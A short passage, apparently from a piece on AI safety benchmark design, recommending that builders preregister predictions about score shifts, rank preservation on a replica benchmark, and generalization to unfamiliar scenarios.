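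Finally, the builders should publish a prediction before they score any model. They might predict that all models will shift by the same amount on the probit scale, and that every pair more than a stated distance apart will keep its order on the replica. For models trained on scenarios like the original benchmark, they might predict an extra drop in the unfamiliar situations but not on the replica. If those models did equally well in the unfamiliar situations, the training would have made them safer beyond the scenarios it covered.
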